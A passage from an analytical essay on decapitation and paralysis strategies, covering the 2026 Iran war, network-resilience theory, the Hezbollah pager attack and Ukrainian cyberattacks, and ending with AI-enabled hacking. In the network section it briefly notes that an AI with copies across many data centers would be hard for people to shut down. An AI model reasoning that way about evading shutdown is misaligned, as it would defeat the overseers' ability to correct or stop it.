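| Dependence | Low: many units fought without orders from Kyiv | The raid needed only one man, but the state had a successor ready |
| Reach | Most fixed air defenses, few mobile ones and none of the top leaders | Maduro and the air defenses along one corridor |
| Persistence | About a day of disorder in the air defenses | A few hours, which was enough for the raid |
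| Exploitation | Russian troops arrived late and never took Kyiv | The Americans left with Maduro and occupied nothing |

The raid on Caracas succeeded largely because its aim was narrow. A few hundred troops could capture a president, but controlling a country of nearly 30 million people would have taken a much larger force. Russia sent more than a hundred battalion-sized groups into Ukraine, a larger country, and failed to subdue it. Maduro's capture is therefore good evidence that a skilled attacker can briefly blind a weak defender, but it does little to show that anyone can take over a country this way.

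How much the attackers could reach depended heavily on what the defenders did beforehand. Ukraine scattered its launchers with only hours to spare. Venezuela had watched an American fleet gather for about four months and still left its launchers in the open without camouflage. The Americans had better intelligence and aircraft than the Russians, so preparation can't explain the whole difference, but better preparation by Venezuela would have made the Americans' work harder.

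The Americans needed less than three hours in Venezuela, so a day of disorder like Ukraine's would have been more than enough for them. The Russians had planned to take Kyiv in three days, and Ukraine's air defenses had recovered by then.

Russia did exploit its surprise in the south. The Russians seized tax, health, housing and police records in the towns they occupied to work out who lived where and who had connections to the Ukrainian state. Security troops controlled the streets and raided homes, and the FSB found enough collaborators to run local administrations. This required troops who stayed, whereas the Americans had left Caracas before dawn.

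## Centralized and decentralized targets, and the 2026 war on Iran

Many Ukrainian units kept fighting in February 2022 without orders from Kyiv, which is one reason Russia's plan failed. Military writers often say that decentralized forces like these are hard to paralyze, because no single loss stops the rest. Network theory, the mathematical study of points and the links between them, makes this idea more precise. Iran had spent two decades preparing to fight without its leaders when the United States and Israel killed many of them in 2026.

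### Random failure and deliberate attack

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared the effects of removing points from two kinds of network. Each simulated network had 10,000 points and 20,000 links. Every link joins two points, so each point had four links on average.

In the first network, the three physicists linked pairs of points at random, and most points had roughly four links. They built the second network one point at a time, and made each new point more likely to link to points that already had many links. People do something similar when they link new websites to well-known ones. The result is a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have a huge number of links and most points have only a few.

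The physicists then removed points from each network, either at random, to mimic machines breaking down, or starting with the best connected, as a well-informed attacker would. Removing 5 percent of the scale-free network's points at random did not lengthen the average route between the remaining points, but removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled it. In the evenly linked network, the method made little difference because no point mattered much more than any other.

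Random failures do little harm to a scale-free network because they usually miss the hubs. If 100 of the 10,000 points are hubs, losing 500 points at random removes only about five hubs.

Albert and colleagues also measured when each network broke into small pieces, and they repeated the test on a map of the Internet and a sample of the web:

| Network | Points | Effect of random losses | Share of best-connected points whose loss breaks it up |
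|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly linked model | 10,000 | Breaks up at about 28 percent | About 28 percent |
| Scale-free model | 10,000 | Shrinks slowly, with no sudden breakup | 18 percent |
| Internet | 6,209 | Mostly holds together | 3 percent |
| Sample of the web | 325,729 | Mostly holds together | 6.7 percent |

Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, found a general way to calculate when random losses break up a large network. It depends on a number called κ (kappa), which is the average of the squared number of links per point, divided by the average number of links. κ is also the number of links you should expect at a point that you reached by following a link. You arrived by one of them, so κ − 1 lead onward. If a fraction f of all points has failed at random, only (1 − f)(κ − 1) of those onward links still lead anywhere. The network holds together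 while that number is above 1, so it breaks up when

f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1).

In a randomly linked network averaging 4 links per point, the average squared number of links is 20, so κ = 20/4 = 5 and f = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The network breaks up only after three-quarters of its points have failed. The review *Network resilience* (2020) gives a shorter formula for this kind of network, with the same result.

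This is far above the 28 percent in the simulation, although both figures are for evenly linked networks with four links per point. The formula follows from a short derivation, so the 28 percent is probably too low. The contrast between random failure and attack in scale-free networks doesn't depend on the simulated figure.

Hubs raise κ a great deal because the calculation squares each point's number of links. If κ is 101, random failures have to remove 99 percent of the points to break up the network, and *Network resilience* puts the Internet's threshold even higher. An attacker would look for the same hubs that protect the network from random failures.

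The extreme case is a star, in which, for example, 20 outer points each have a single link to the same center. If one of the 21 points fails at random, the chance is 20 in 21 that it is an outer point and the rest stay connected. An attacker who removes the center leaves 20 points with no links at all. Theorists of paralysis hoped that enemy states would be like this, but people trying to shut down an AI with copies in many data centers would face something much less like a star.

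### What the network model leaves out

The Internet results overstate the danger. In 2005 the engineer John Doyle and several colleagues argued that real routing networks are not wired like the scale-free model. A router can handle many slow links or a few fast ones, so the machines in the middle of the network, which need fast links, tend to have few of them. The machines with the most links are often near the edge, where they connect local customers. An attacker who removed them would cut off those customers but leave the middle working.

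Each point on the Internet map was also an entire network under one organization's control, such as a telephone company's, rather than a single machine. Removing the best-connected 3 percent would mean reaching and disabling about 186 of these networks at nearly the same time, which is much harder than one might expect from the percentage.

The model also leaves out change over time. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review, covers only how points are connected, but acknowledges that tolerance of errors almost always involves such change. Leaving it out can make an attack look less or more damaging than it is. Traffic from a failed hub may overload its neighbors and make the attack worse, but engineers may have the hub working again by the evening. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, by Cohen, Erez and colleagues, points out that an attack can also do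 serious harm without breaking up the network.

For armies, the model's biggest omission is delegation. In the model, a point that has lost its links counts as destroyed. But a platoon that has lost its radio still has its rifles, and whether it can do anything useful depends on what its commander told it beforehand.

### Mission command and mosaic defense

Historians usually trace mission command, which John Boyd favored, to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. Its generals could not direct widely spread troops by messenger, so they left many decisions to subordinates.

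Suppose a commander wants to keep an enemy from crossing a river before Friday. If she controls everything herself, she tells each company where to dig in and when to fire. A company that loses contact won't know what to do when boats appear a mile upstream. Under mission command, she explains the aim, gives each company a stretch of the bank, and lets its captain decide the rest. A company that loses contact can still move upstream and stop the boats.

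The companies still need ammunition, and captains who have never made their own decisions will probably make bad ones at first. The commander also loses some ability to change the plan. If she decides on Wednesday to let the enemy cross the river into a trap, a company without a radio may ruin the plan by defending the river.

Under Iran's doctrine of mosaic defense, regional units can keep fighting without central command. According to Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026), General Mohammad Jafari of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps introduced it in 2005. The Guard, which protects Iran's political system and operates alongside the regular army, reorganized itself into 31 commands, each with its own logistics and freedom to maneuver within directions set in advance.

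Iranian officers had watched the United States defeat Iraq in 2003 and wanted to survive the loss of their own leaders. But they designed the doctrine mainly for a land invasion. The regular army would meet the invaders first. The Guard and the Basij, a volunteer militia under its control, would then ambush them in cities and attack their supply lines in the mountains.

### The June 2025 war

Mosaic defense did not work well in its first big test. On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked and tried to kill the key figures in Iran's chain of command within 48 hours. Iran fired back that night, and over 12 days it launched between 370 and 550 ballistic missiles and more than 1,000 drones. But its later attacks were smaller and less coordinated than its first. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites before the war ended on 24 June.

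Israel had killed generals but also destroyed launchers and radars, so the decline doesn't prove that Iranian command had failed. Small Wars Journal attributes the decline to both causes, and describes empty command posts and confusion among the survivors. Iran was not paralyzed, since it launched its last attack minutes before the fighting stopped. For 20 years its doctrine had been designed for dispersed command, at least on paper, but losing its commanders still seems to have hurt it badly.

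After the war, Iran reorganized its forces to survive another attempt at decapitation. In *How Iran's regime maintains its grip on power despite devastating losses*, George and Ledur describe a "layered system" in which several people stood ready to replace each important leader.

### The campaign from 28 February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, after a large American military buildup that had given it plenty of warning. An Israeli strike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, with the help of American intelligence, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). The defense minister and other senior officials also died that day. Cyber operations had disrupted Iranian communications before the first large strikes.

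The opening of the 2026 war was a parallel attack on a larger scale than John Warden could have achieved in 1991. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* compares the opening days of the two wars. The Coalition hit just over 150 targets on its main attack plan in 24 hours in 1991, while American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the same time in 2026.

Iran was firing missiles and drones at Israel, Qatar and Bahrain within hours. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the next day that military units were "isolated" and acting on general instructions they had received in advance. Mosaic defense is supposed to work this way, but Araghchi also had an obvious reason to tell the attackers that killing more leaders would be useless.

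The attacks did disrupt the succession. Israeli strikes hit the clerics who had to choose the next supreme leader, so they voted remotely. On 8 March they announced their choice of Khamenei's son, Mojtaba, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). Daily Sabah's *6 months into Iran war, costly stalemate looks most likely endgame* (2026) reports that the attacks had maimed Mojtaba. On 18 March Iran confirmed the deaths of its intelligence minister and of Ali Larijani, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council.

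Iran's government had killed protesters across the country in January, and officials in the region thought Khamenei's death might bring crowds back into the streets. In the first week of the war, European, Arab and American officials saw no significant defections and no uprising. The police and the Basij kept patrolling. George and Ledur quote the analyst Gregory Brew, who thought many of the buildings under attack were probably empty. Patrols on motorbikes can intimidate a neighborhood without a barracks, and they can scatter when aircraft arrive.

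### AI-assisted targeting

American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. They averaged about 325 targets a day after the first day. Planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines hundreds of intelligence sources and recommends targets. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, reportedly added a layer of reasoning to Maven.

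Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, confirmed on 11 March that his staff was using AI. He said it could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that humans still made the final decisions about what to shoot. As DefenseScoop points out, he did not name any systems, so the accounts of what Maven and Claude did rely on other reporting.

Defense One (2026) lists some of the work that goes into a strike. Specialists match the target with a weapon, a lawyer explains the consequences of hitting it, and planners turn the target list into orders for each unit. AI can shorten several of these steps. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that in a demonstration, an American army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. But nobody has shown publicly how much slower the 2026 campaign would have been without AI.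 The Americans also had months to prepare and more precise weapons than in earlier wars.

In principle, this speed also helps meet the persistence condition. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says American officials valued Maven partly because it could reselect targets quickly, allowing new strikes before Iran recovered.

The worst known mistake came on the first day, when an American strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Pentagon has not published its investigation. News reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Defense One takes the strike as a sign that Maven was producing targets faster than humans could check them. That may be right,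 but the planners had weeks before the war to check their opening targets, so carelessness with old records seems at least as likely as haste.

By July, Cooper was reportedly telling officials in Washington that the target list was "mostly exhausted," though Iran was still attacking ships and American bases. AI had helped the Americans work through the list quickly, but most of what Iran was fighting with was not on it.

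### Missiles, launchers and tunnels

In March, Israel estimated that it had put a large share of Iran's missile launchers out of action. President Donald Trump later said that Iran had perhaps 18 or 19 percent of its missile capability left. But a leaked CIA assessment from early May found that Iran still had about 75 percent of its mobile launchers and 70 percent of its missiles, according to press reports summarized in secretaryrofdefenserock's *Square Peg in a Round Hole*. Iran had started the war with roughly 2,500 ballistic missiles, so it would have had about 1,750 left. According to another report, Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which much of the world's oil leaves the Persian Gulf.

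Part of the disagreement may come from different ways of counting launchers. Israel included those it had trapped by bombing the entrances to underground bases. Crews could dig these out, and they had a month to do so after a ceasefire in early April, so a launcher could have been out of action in March and back in service by May. The leak is also a single estimate that outsiders can't check.

Earlier campaigns make the CIA's figures easier to believe. In 1943 and 1944, the Allies found 96 sites that Germany was building to launch flying bombs at Britain, and bombed them so heavily that the Germans used no more than two. The Germans switched to small, camouflaged sites with prefabricated buildings, and in the summer of 1944 they launched more than 80 flying bombs a day. In 1991, Coalition pilots and special forces reported destroying about 100 of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but American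 intelligence later could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any.

Faster decisions help only a little against weapons like these. AI can help send an aircraft sooner once someone has seen a launcher, but it can't reveal one parked inside a mountain.

### From ceasefire to stalemate

Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed in the first days of the war, and insurers largely stopped covering ships that used it. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in early April, and the US Navy then blockaded Iran's ports. In mid-June they signed a memorandum that was supposed to reopen the strait and start 60 days of negotiations. The memorandum lasted about three weeks. Iran attacked ships, American aircraft struck about 170 targets over two nights in July, and Trump declared the ceasefire over.

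Talks through Qatar ended without a breakthrough at the start of November, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026). Trump has acknowledged that the war probably contributed to his party's defeats in that month's midterm elections.

By 4 December, Iran's top security official was insisting on seven conditions for reopening the strait, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The United States was blockading Iran again and had turned back at least 163 vessels. It had also destroyed two sea drones with which Iran was trying to lay mines. International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that American aircraft were bombing missile sites along the coast.

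It is hard to tell how closed the strait is. The American military says it has guided more than 4,000 ships out of the Gulf in recent months, but O'Connor describes only a few tankers risking the passage.

### Damage done and aims not met

David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of 1991, praised the campaign against Iran on 4 March in the Mitchell Institute's *Operation Epic Fury*. He described it as coherent, with each strike serving a larger goal, and said the attackers were aiming for "systemic paralysis" of Iran's military instead of destruction for its own sake. Other speakers said that Iran was no longer firing radar-guided missiles at aircraft, and that a badly weakened Iran would be a good result even without a change of government. Deptula added that the political outcome was a separate question.

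Cooper went further and said his forces had met their military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. That claim is hard to accept now that Iran has spent months attacking ships and American bases. But he was right if he meant only that Iran had far fewer ships, factories and air defenses than before.

William Owen, the editor of Military Strategy Magazine, blamed the politicians. He argued in May that many academics underestimate air power, which could have wrecked Iran's oil industry, power stations and transport. He called it "negligent" to base a campaign on the hope that Iranians would rise up. Owen is right about the uprising, but the bigger campaign he had in mind would have caused enormous suffering. In 1991, the bombing of Iraq's power stations did far more harm to civilians than to the army.

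Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco argue in Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* that the United States fought two air wars and won the less important one, at high altitude, where its aircraft could destroy almost anything they found. Close to the surface, Iran used drones costing tens of thousands of dollars each to make a 21-mile-wide strait too dangerous for most ships. The threat of such attacks also pushed American aircraft and carriers farther away, while a drone from the Iranian coast could reach a tanker in minutes. Iran could keep ships away without hitting many of them, as long as shipowners and insurers believed it might attack.

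Just Security adds that killing Khamenei on the first day used up the attackers' most powerful threat before bargaining began. It also showed the surviving leaders that they were fighting for their lives. The attackers had moved faster than Iran could react, but they had no further operation ready to exploit this, so the benefit soon faded.

The admirers and critics mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what counts as success. The attackers paralyzed Iran's air defenses, much as the Coalition had paralyzed Iraq's in 1991, but they did not paralyze the Iranian state, which still chose leaders, negotiated and fought.

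### How much decentralization helped Iran

Iran's quick retaliation is the best evidence that decentralization worked. If units had needed approval from Khamenei or a general who had been killed, they might not have fired for a day or more. *Will the War Change Iran's Way of War?* (Rinder and Tabatabai, 2026) found no obvious paralysis after Khamenei's death, and Iran's attacks intensified over the next few days.

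But Iran already had mosaic defense in June 2025, so the doctrine alone can't explain why Iran did better in 2026. The second time, it also had more warning, had named replacements, and attacked targets all over the Gulf that were easier to reach than Israel. Most of the doctrine went untested because nobody invaded Iran.

The government probably survived mainly because the attackers never invaded or tried to occupy Iran, which is about four times the size of Iraq. Iran's police and militias had no armed rival on the ground. Even if every Iranian unit had waited for orders, the government could have named a new leader in eight days and dug out its missiles afterward. Decentralization explains the first few days of the war much better than the next nine months.

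Iran was also less decentralized than the word "mosaic" suggests. Its forces had learned to operate without central leadership, but Iran had also replaced that leadership. A ceasefire needs leaders who can agree to it and units that will obey them. The April ceasefire ended most of the fighting for a time, despite frequent violations, so leaders in Tehran could evidently still get most of their forces to stop.

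Iran lost some control as a result. Coordination between leaders got harder as more of them died, and Larijani's death removed someone who could turn news from the battlefield into political decisions. Instructions written before a war also become outdated, and a unit that is cut off can't learn that the plan has changed.

Something similar had already happened to Iran's foreign operations. In 2020 the United States killed Qassem Soleimani, who had run Iran's network of allied militias. His successor let the militias in Iraq make more of their own decisions. The network survived, but Rinder and Tabatabai say it became more fragmented and the militias less responsive to Tehran. A state that delegates enough power to survive decapitation may not be able to take all of it back afterward.

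### The pager attack on Hezbollah

Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in Lebanon, also seemed hard to paralyze. It had kept firing rockets throughout its 2006 war with Israel, and its fighters were used to working in small groups. By early 2024, its leaders were so worried about Israel tracing mobile phones that they told members to stop using them. Thousands of members carried pagers, which only receive messages and are much harder to trace.

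Israel had secretly built explosives into the pagers and sold them to Hezbollah through front companies. On 17 September 2024, it detonated thousands of them at almost the same moment, and the next day it blew up many of Hezbollah's walkie-talkies. The explosions killed about 40 people, including at least two children, and wounded more than 3,000. The devices went off in shops, homes and streets, where Israel could not know who was nearby.

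Three days after the first explosions, an airstrike killed the head of Hezbollah's elite force along with other commanders. On 27 September, Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led the group for 32 years. About a week later, with Israeli troops already in southern Lebanon, it killed his likely successor. Hezbollah took a month to name a new leader. Outsiders estimated that it had more than 100,000 rockets and missiles, but it never managed the huge barrages that Israelis had feared. In November it accepted a ceasefire, after insisting for a year that it would keep fighting until Israel stopped its war in Gaza.

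Hezbollah's fighters were scattered, but their pagers came through one supplier. A map of who gave orders to whom would not have shown this hub, which Hezbollah created while trying to make itself safer. Israel met the reach condition without finding thousands of people one by one, because they were already carrying the rigged pagers. The attack probably also made the survivors afraid of their remaining equipment, which would have hampered them even where the equipment still worked.

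Israel needed more than the pagers to defeat Hezbollah. It had spied on the group for years, had destroyed many of its launchers from the air, and had an army across the border. It also killed Hezbollah's leaders faster than the group could replace them. Still, small groups of fighters kept resisting in southern Lebanon, and Hezbollah fired about 250 rockets and drones in one day shortly before the ceasefire.

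Some of the damage lasted. Rinder and Tabatabai describe Hezbollah as the hub of Iran's network of allies, and in 2026 that network gave Iran little help. The Houthis in Yemen waited a month before joining the war. Hezbollah resumed firing rockets at Israel on 2 March, two days after Khamenei's death, but on a much smaller scale than analysts had expected. Israel responded with airstrikes and another ground invasion, and by mid-April the fighting in Lebanon had killed more than 2,000 people.

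## Paralysis by cyberattack: predictions and record

Israel could set off thousands of Hezbollah's pagers at almost the same moment because they had all come through one supplier. Millions of computers also share suppliers and software, and an attacker can reach many of them without crossing a border. Some writers therefore expected hackers to disable a whole country at once, which bombers had mostly failed to do.

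### What the theorists predicted

In *Cyberwar Is Coming!*, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1993) predicted that knowledge would decide wars more than the size or mobility of armies. They used "cyberwar" to mean disrupting the information and communications an enemy needs to know where its forces are, what they can do and which threats to meet first. They compared it to a chess game in which you see the whole board but your opponent sees only their own pieces, so you could win even if you started with fewer pieces.

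Cyberwar, as Arquilla and Ronfeldt described it, did not have to involve computers. Their favorite example was the thirteenth-century Mongol army, which was usually outnumbered but had riders who carried news between distant commanders every day and cavalry that could act on it. They likewise imagined small, mobile forces making a large army surrender, so their idea is closer to Fuller's tanks than to Douhet's bombers. They thought cyberwar might be to the twenty-first century what blitzkrieg had been to the twentieth, though they admitted that the concept was still too speculative to define precisely.

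Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on terrorism and cybersecurity, and Robert Knake made a much more frightening prediction in their 2010 book *Cyber War*. *The Attack Coming From Bytes, Not Bombs* (Kakutani, 2010) retells their scenario, in which blackouts hit more than 100 American cities, trains derail, gas pipelines explode, banks lose their data, and the Pentagon's classified networks stop working. Clarke and Knake thought that several countries could already do this in fifteen minutes without sending a soldier. This would be John Warden's parallel attack carried out without aircraft, and it would kill many people.

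They wrote of such dangers, "These are not hypotheticals," in a passage quoted by Energy Skeptic. They meant that similar things had already happened somewhere, through experiments, mistakes, crime or war. But that doesn't show that one attacker could cause all of them on the same night.

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the scenarios "not terribly realistic" in his *Book Review*, but he took seriously the book's argument that a country as reliant on computers as the United States has much more to lose than North Korea. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin was less dismissive, writing in *Clarke and Knake's "Cyberwar"* (2010) that "we do not know for sure what can be done by cyber means." That was fair at the time, but hackers have since attacked Ukraine often enough to provide some evidence.

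### Five attacks and how long they lasted

Western governments trace the first three attacks in the table to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. They blame Russia for the fourth, and Ukraine's security service blames Sandworm for the fifth. The figures for the first three come from *The Subversive Trilemma*, for which Maschmeyer interviewed Ukrainian investigators and studied technical reports.

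| Attack | People or machines affected | Preparation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut, December 2015 | 230,000 people | 19 months | 6 hours |
| Power cut in Kyiv, December 2016 | Enough power for about 600,000 homes | 12 months after the first power cut | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | About 500,000 computers in Ukraine, and organizations in 65 countries | 6 months | Days or weeks, with some data lost for good |
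| Viasat, February 2022 | Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe | Unknown | Days for the network, weeks for many modems |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | About 24 million mobile customers | At least 7 months | 1 day for the first services, 8 days for all |

In 2015 the hackers disconnected about thirty substations, flooded the power companies' phone lines with calls and then erased data from their computers. The blackout affected less than 1 percent of Ukraine's population, and employees restored power by operating the equipment by hand. A year later the hackers tried to do lasting damage to equipment in Kyiv, but they made a mistake and failed. The staff had also learned from the first attack and switched to manual control much faster.

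The recovery was quick partly because the equipment was old enough to have manual controls and people knew how to use them. A more automated country might take longer to recover, even if its computers were harder to break into.

NotPetya was malicious software that destroyed the data on each computer it infected. It spread from an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used, and it cost Ukraine roughly 0.5 percent of its GDP that year. It also reached the Danish shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and did so in about ten days. Maersk's chairman said that staff handled around 80 percent of the usual volume without their normal systems. The recovery also depended on luck, because Maersk needed a copy of a crucial network directory, and the only one left was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it.

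The Viasat cyberattack is the best test of paralysis because it came about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine and disabled satellite modems that the Ukrainian military used. In a Carnegie Endowment study, Bateman says it is plausible but unconfirmed that the attack worsened communications at the front, and that traditional jamming gave the Russians an edge near Kyiv. A Ukrainian official at first described a huge loss of communications, but later said the army had mostly relied on landlines and kept the satellite link as a backup.

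The attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, disabled far more people's communications than the other attacks did. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the company since at least May and had destroyed the core of its network. Some air-raid warnings failed, and crowds bought SIM cards from rival operators. Those cards would have been useless if the hackers had disabled all three big mobile operators. The army didn't depend on Kyivstar and kept fighting much as before.

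The power cut in Caracas during the 2026 American raid might belong in the table, but its cause remains unclear. Hackers have also attacked Ukraine many other times. Anticoruptie.md's *Cyber Aspects of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict* reports that the CyberPeace Institute had documented more than 650 pro-Russian attacks by mid-2025, none of which had a decisive effect on the battlefield.

### Cyberattacks and the fighting in Ukraine

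Famous cases could be misleading if many smaller cyberattacks were helping one side unnoticed. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019) looked for such an effect in the first years of the war in eastern Ukraine. They recorded the date and the side responsible for about 1,800 cyberattacks and 26,000 acts of violence between 2014 and 2016.

They then used a statistical model to predict each side's actions on a given day from both sides' actions on the days before. If hackers were blinding units or delaying orders, the amount of fighting should have changed after a burst of cyberattacks, but the attacks had little or no effect on it. Violence by one side did predict violence by the other. Hackers also had trouble responding to events on the battlefield. Kostyuk and Zhukov found much the same in data from Syria's civil war.

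This is good evidence against the idea that routine hacking wins battles, but weaker evidence that a rare, carefully planned attack couldn't. Most of the cyberattacks in the data were minor, such as taking a website offline briefly, and a daily count treats the 2015 blackout the same as any of these. The data also come largely from public reports, so they leave out successful attacks that nobody noticed or admitted to. And stolen information might help an army weeks later, an effect that would probably not show up in a model of day-to-day changes.

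### Maschmeyer's trilemma

Maschmeyer has an explanation for these disappointing results. Hackers work by secretly exploiting systems that other people built and can repair. He argues that this forces them to trade off three things:

- Speed: how soon an operation has an effect after work on it begins.
- Intensity: how badly it harms each target, and how many targets it harms.
- Control: how well the hackers control the systems they break into and what happens afterwards.

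Maschmeyer thinks hackers can maximize at most two of three things at once: the speed of an attack, its size, and their control over it. Hackers who hurry learn less about the target, so they make more mistakes. If they break into more systems, they are more likely to be caught. They can get more control by studying each system carefully and limiting the damage, but that makes the attack slower and smaller.

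Suppose hackers want to shut down 100 power companies on the same night, and each company has a 1 percent chance per month of noticing them and warning the rest. After six months, hackers inside one company would have a 94 percent chance of still being hidden, but hackers inside all 100 would have about a 0.2 percent chance, because every company would have to miss them every month.

The example assumes that a warning ends the operation, but often it doesn't. The Ukrainian power companies found signs of the intruders months before the 2015 blackout and did nothing about them.

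Maschmeyer tests the trilemma on five operations against Ukraine. One was a 2014 attack on the election commission, which the hackers prepared in two or three months. They disabled its computers days before a presidential election but had overlooked its backups, and the commission recovered within about 20 hours. NotPetya was quick and enormous but went out of control. It even hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, and the United States responded with sanctions. The same hackers had already begun a similar operation, BadRabbit. They spent about a year on it and made it easier to contain. It struck four months after NotPetya, affected about 200 targets, most of them in Russia, and accomplished almost nothing.

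The two power cuts fit the trilemma less well. Maschmeyer says the second took 31 months, longer than the first, because the hackers wanted to do more damage. But that figure includes the 19 months they spent on the first attack. The additional work took only 12 months, so the hackers had become faster even though the second attack was more ambitious. This suggests that hackers can weaken the trilemma as they gain skill. Five operations, four of them by the same group, also can't show how strongly it constrains everyone else.

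Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepts that hackers face trade-offs but objects that Maschmeyer ignores several key factors when he concludes that hacking operations have little use. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that anyone who relies on secret exploitation faces the trilemma, and that cyber operations tend to become less effective as a goal becomes more important and urgent. They should therefore work worst in a crisis, when an attacker would most want to paralyze an enemy. That seems right for an attacker who starts preparing when the crisis begins, but a patient one could have started years earlier.

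### Access held in reserve

States may also be saving their best tools for a major war. A victim usually learns from an attack which flaws to fix, so a government would be foolish to use its best access in a minor dispute. If so, the public record understates how powerful cyberattacks can be.

The best evidence of preparation for paralysis by cyberattack is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies reported that the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organizations in the United States and its territories, including Guam, and had been inside some of them for at least five years. The networks held little worth spying on, so the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war. China denies this.

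Volt Typhoon fits the part of the trilemma in which attackers give up speed, and Maschmeyer names rivalry between nuclear powers such as the United States and China as a case where cyber operations might be worthwhile. Five years is also enough time to study a water plant. But access to a utility's network doesn't by itself let hackers shut the utility down, let alone keep it shut. In Ukraine, hackers who had reached the software that displayed and controlled the power equipment needed another 14 months to learn how to use it, and then caused a blackout of only six hours. The Americans also found at least some of the Volt Typhoon intruders before China used their access.

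The war in Ukraine is some evidence against the idea that states are holding back their best cyberattacks. Russia had strong reasons to use its best cyber tools in February 2022, at least against military communications, and the results were modest. It was sparing the power grid then, but when it began attacking the grid in October, it relied mainly on missiles and drones. Between those dates, Ukraine stopped a cyberattack on a power company that officials said could have cut off power to about two million people. Missiles were more reliable, and they destroyed equipment that nobody could restart by hand. An attacker without missiles wouldn't have that alternative.

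### What AI had changed by December 2026

Most of the hackers' preparation in these cases was skilled work at a computer, such as learning how a system worked, finding its flaws and writing software to exploit them. AI can now do much of this quickly and cheaply.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and learned from failures immediately. One was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. But the NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice could prevent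 nearly everything it had seen.

The situation was changing quickly. Only three weeks earlier, officials had said that AI was uncovering far more software flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that month of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek. Targeting a power company does not necessarily shut it down, and neither agency described anything like the paralysis of a country.

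The models had improved a great deal. In April, Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

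By December there was stronger evidence. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, even though it contained no planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability." AI agents had also broken into real companies' systems during tests that summer.

All this should mean more intrusions, but whether it brings paralysis closer depends on whether AI eases the whole trilemma or only part of it. AI clearly helps with speed, and many copies of a model can work on many targets at once. It may help less with control. The NCSC found that the AI tools it saw were easy to detect, though it warned that future ones might be stealthier.

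In the example of the 100 power companies, if AI cut the preparation from six months to one week, the hackers' chance of staying hidden would rise from 0.2 percent to 78 percent. But if the AI also made each company ten times as likely to notice it, the chance would be only 7 percent. So an AI that was both fast and quiet would be much more dangerous than one that was only fast. These numbers are made up, and a real attacker would also have to learn how 100 different companies run their equipment. It is unclear whether AI could do that in a week.

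The AI would also have to keep the power companies out of action. It could attack again each time engineers restored a system, much as Allied bombers kept returning to Germany's fuel plants. Repeated attacks work less well once engineers have disconnected the system and are running it by hand. Nobody has publicly shown whether AI can keep a national power grid or telephone network down for weeks through hacking alone.

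Defenders also have AI. The developers of Linux, the software that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October. But fixes only help those who install them. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses are not mature enough to rely on.

### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

A flaw shared by thousands of organizations would let an attacker skip much of the work of breaking into them one by one. Such a flaw would be most worrying in cryptography, which computers use to keep messages secret and to check who sent a message or software update. If an attacker could fake a message's or update's origin, machines all over the world might accept false instructions as genuine, which would make the reach condition far easier to meet.

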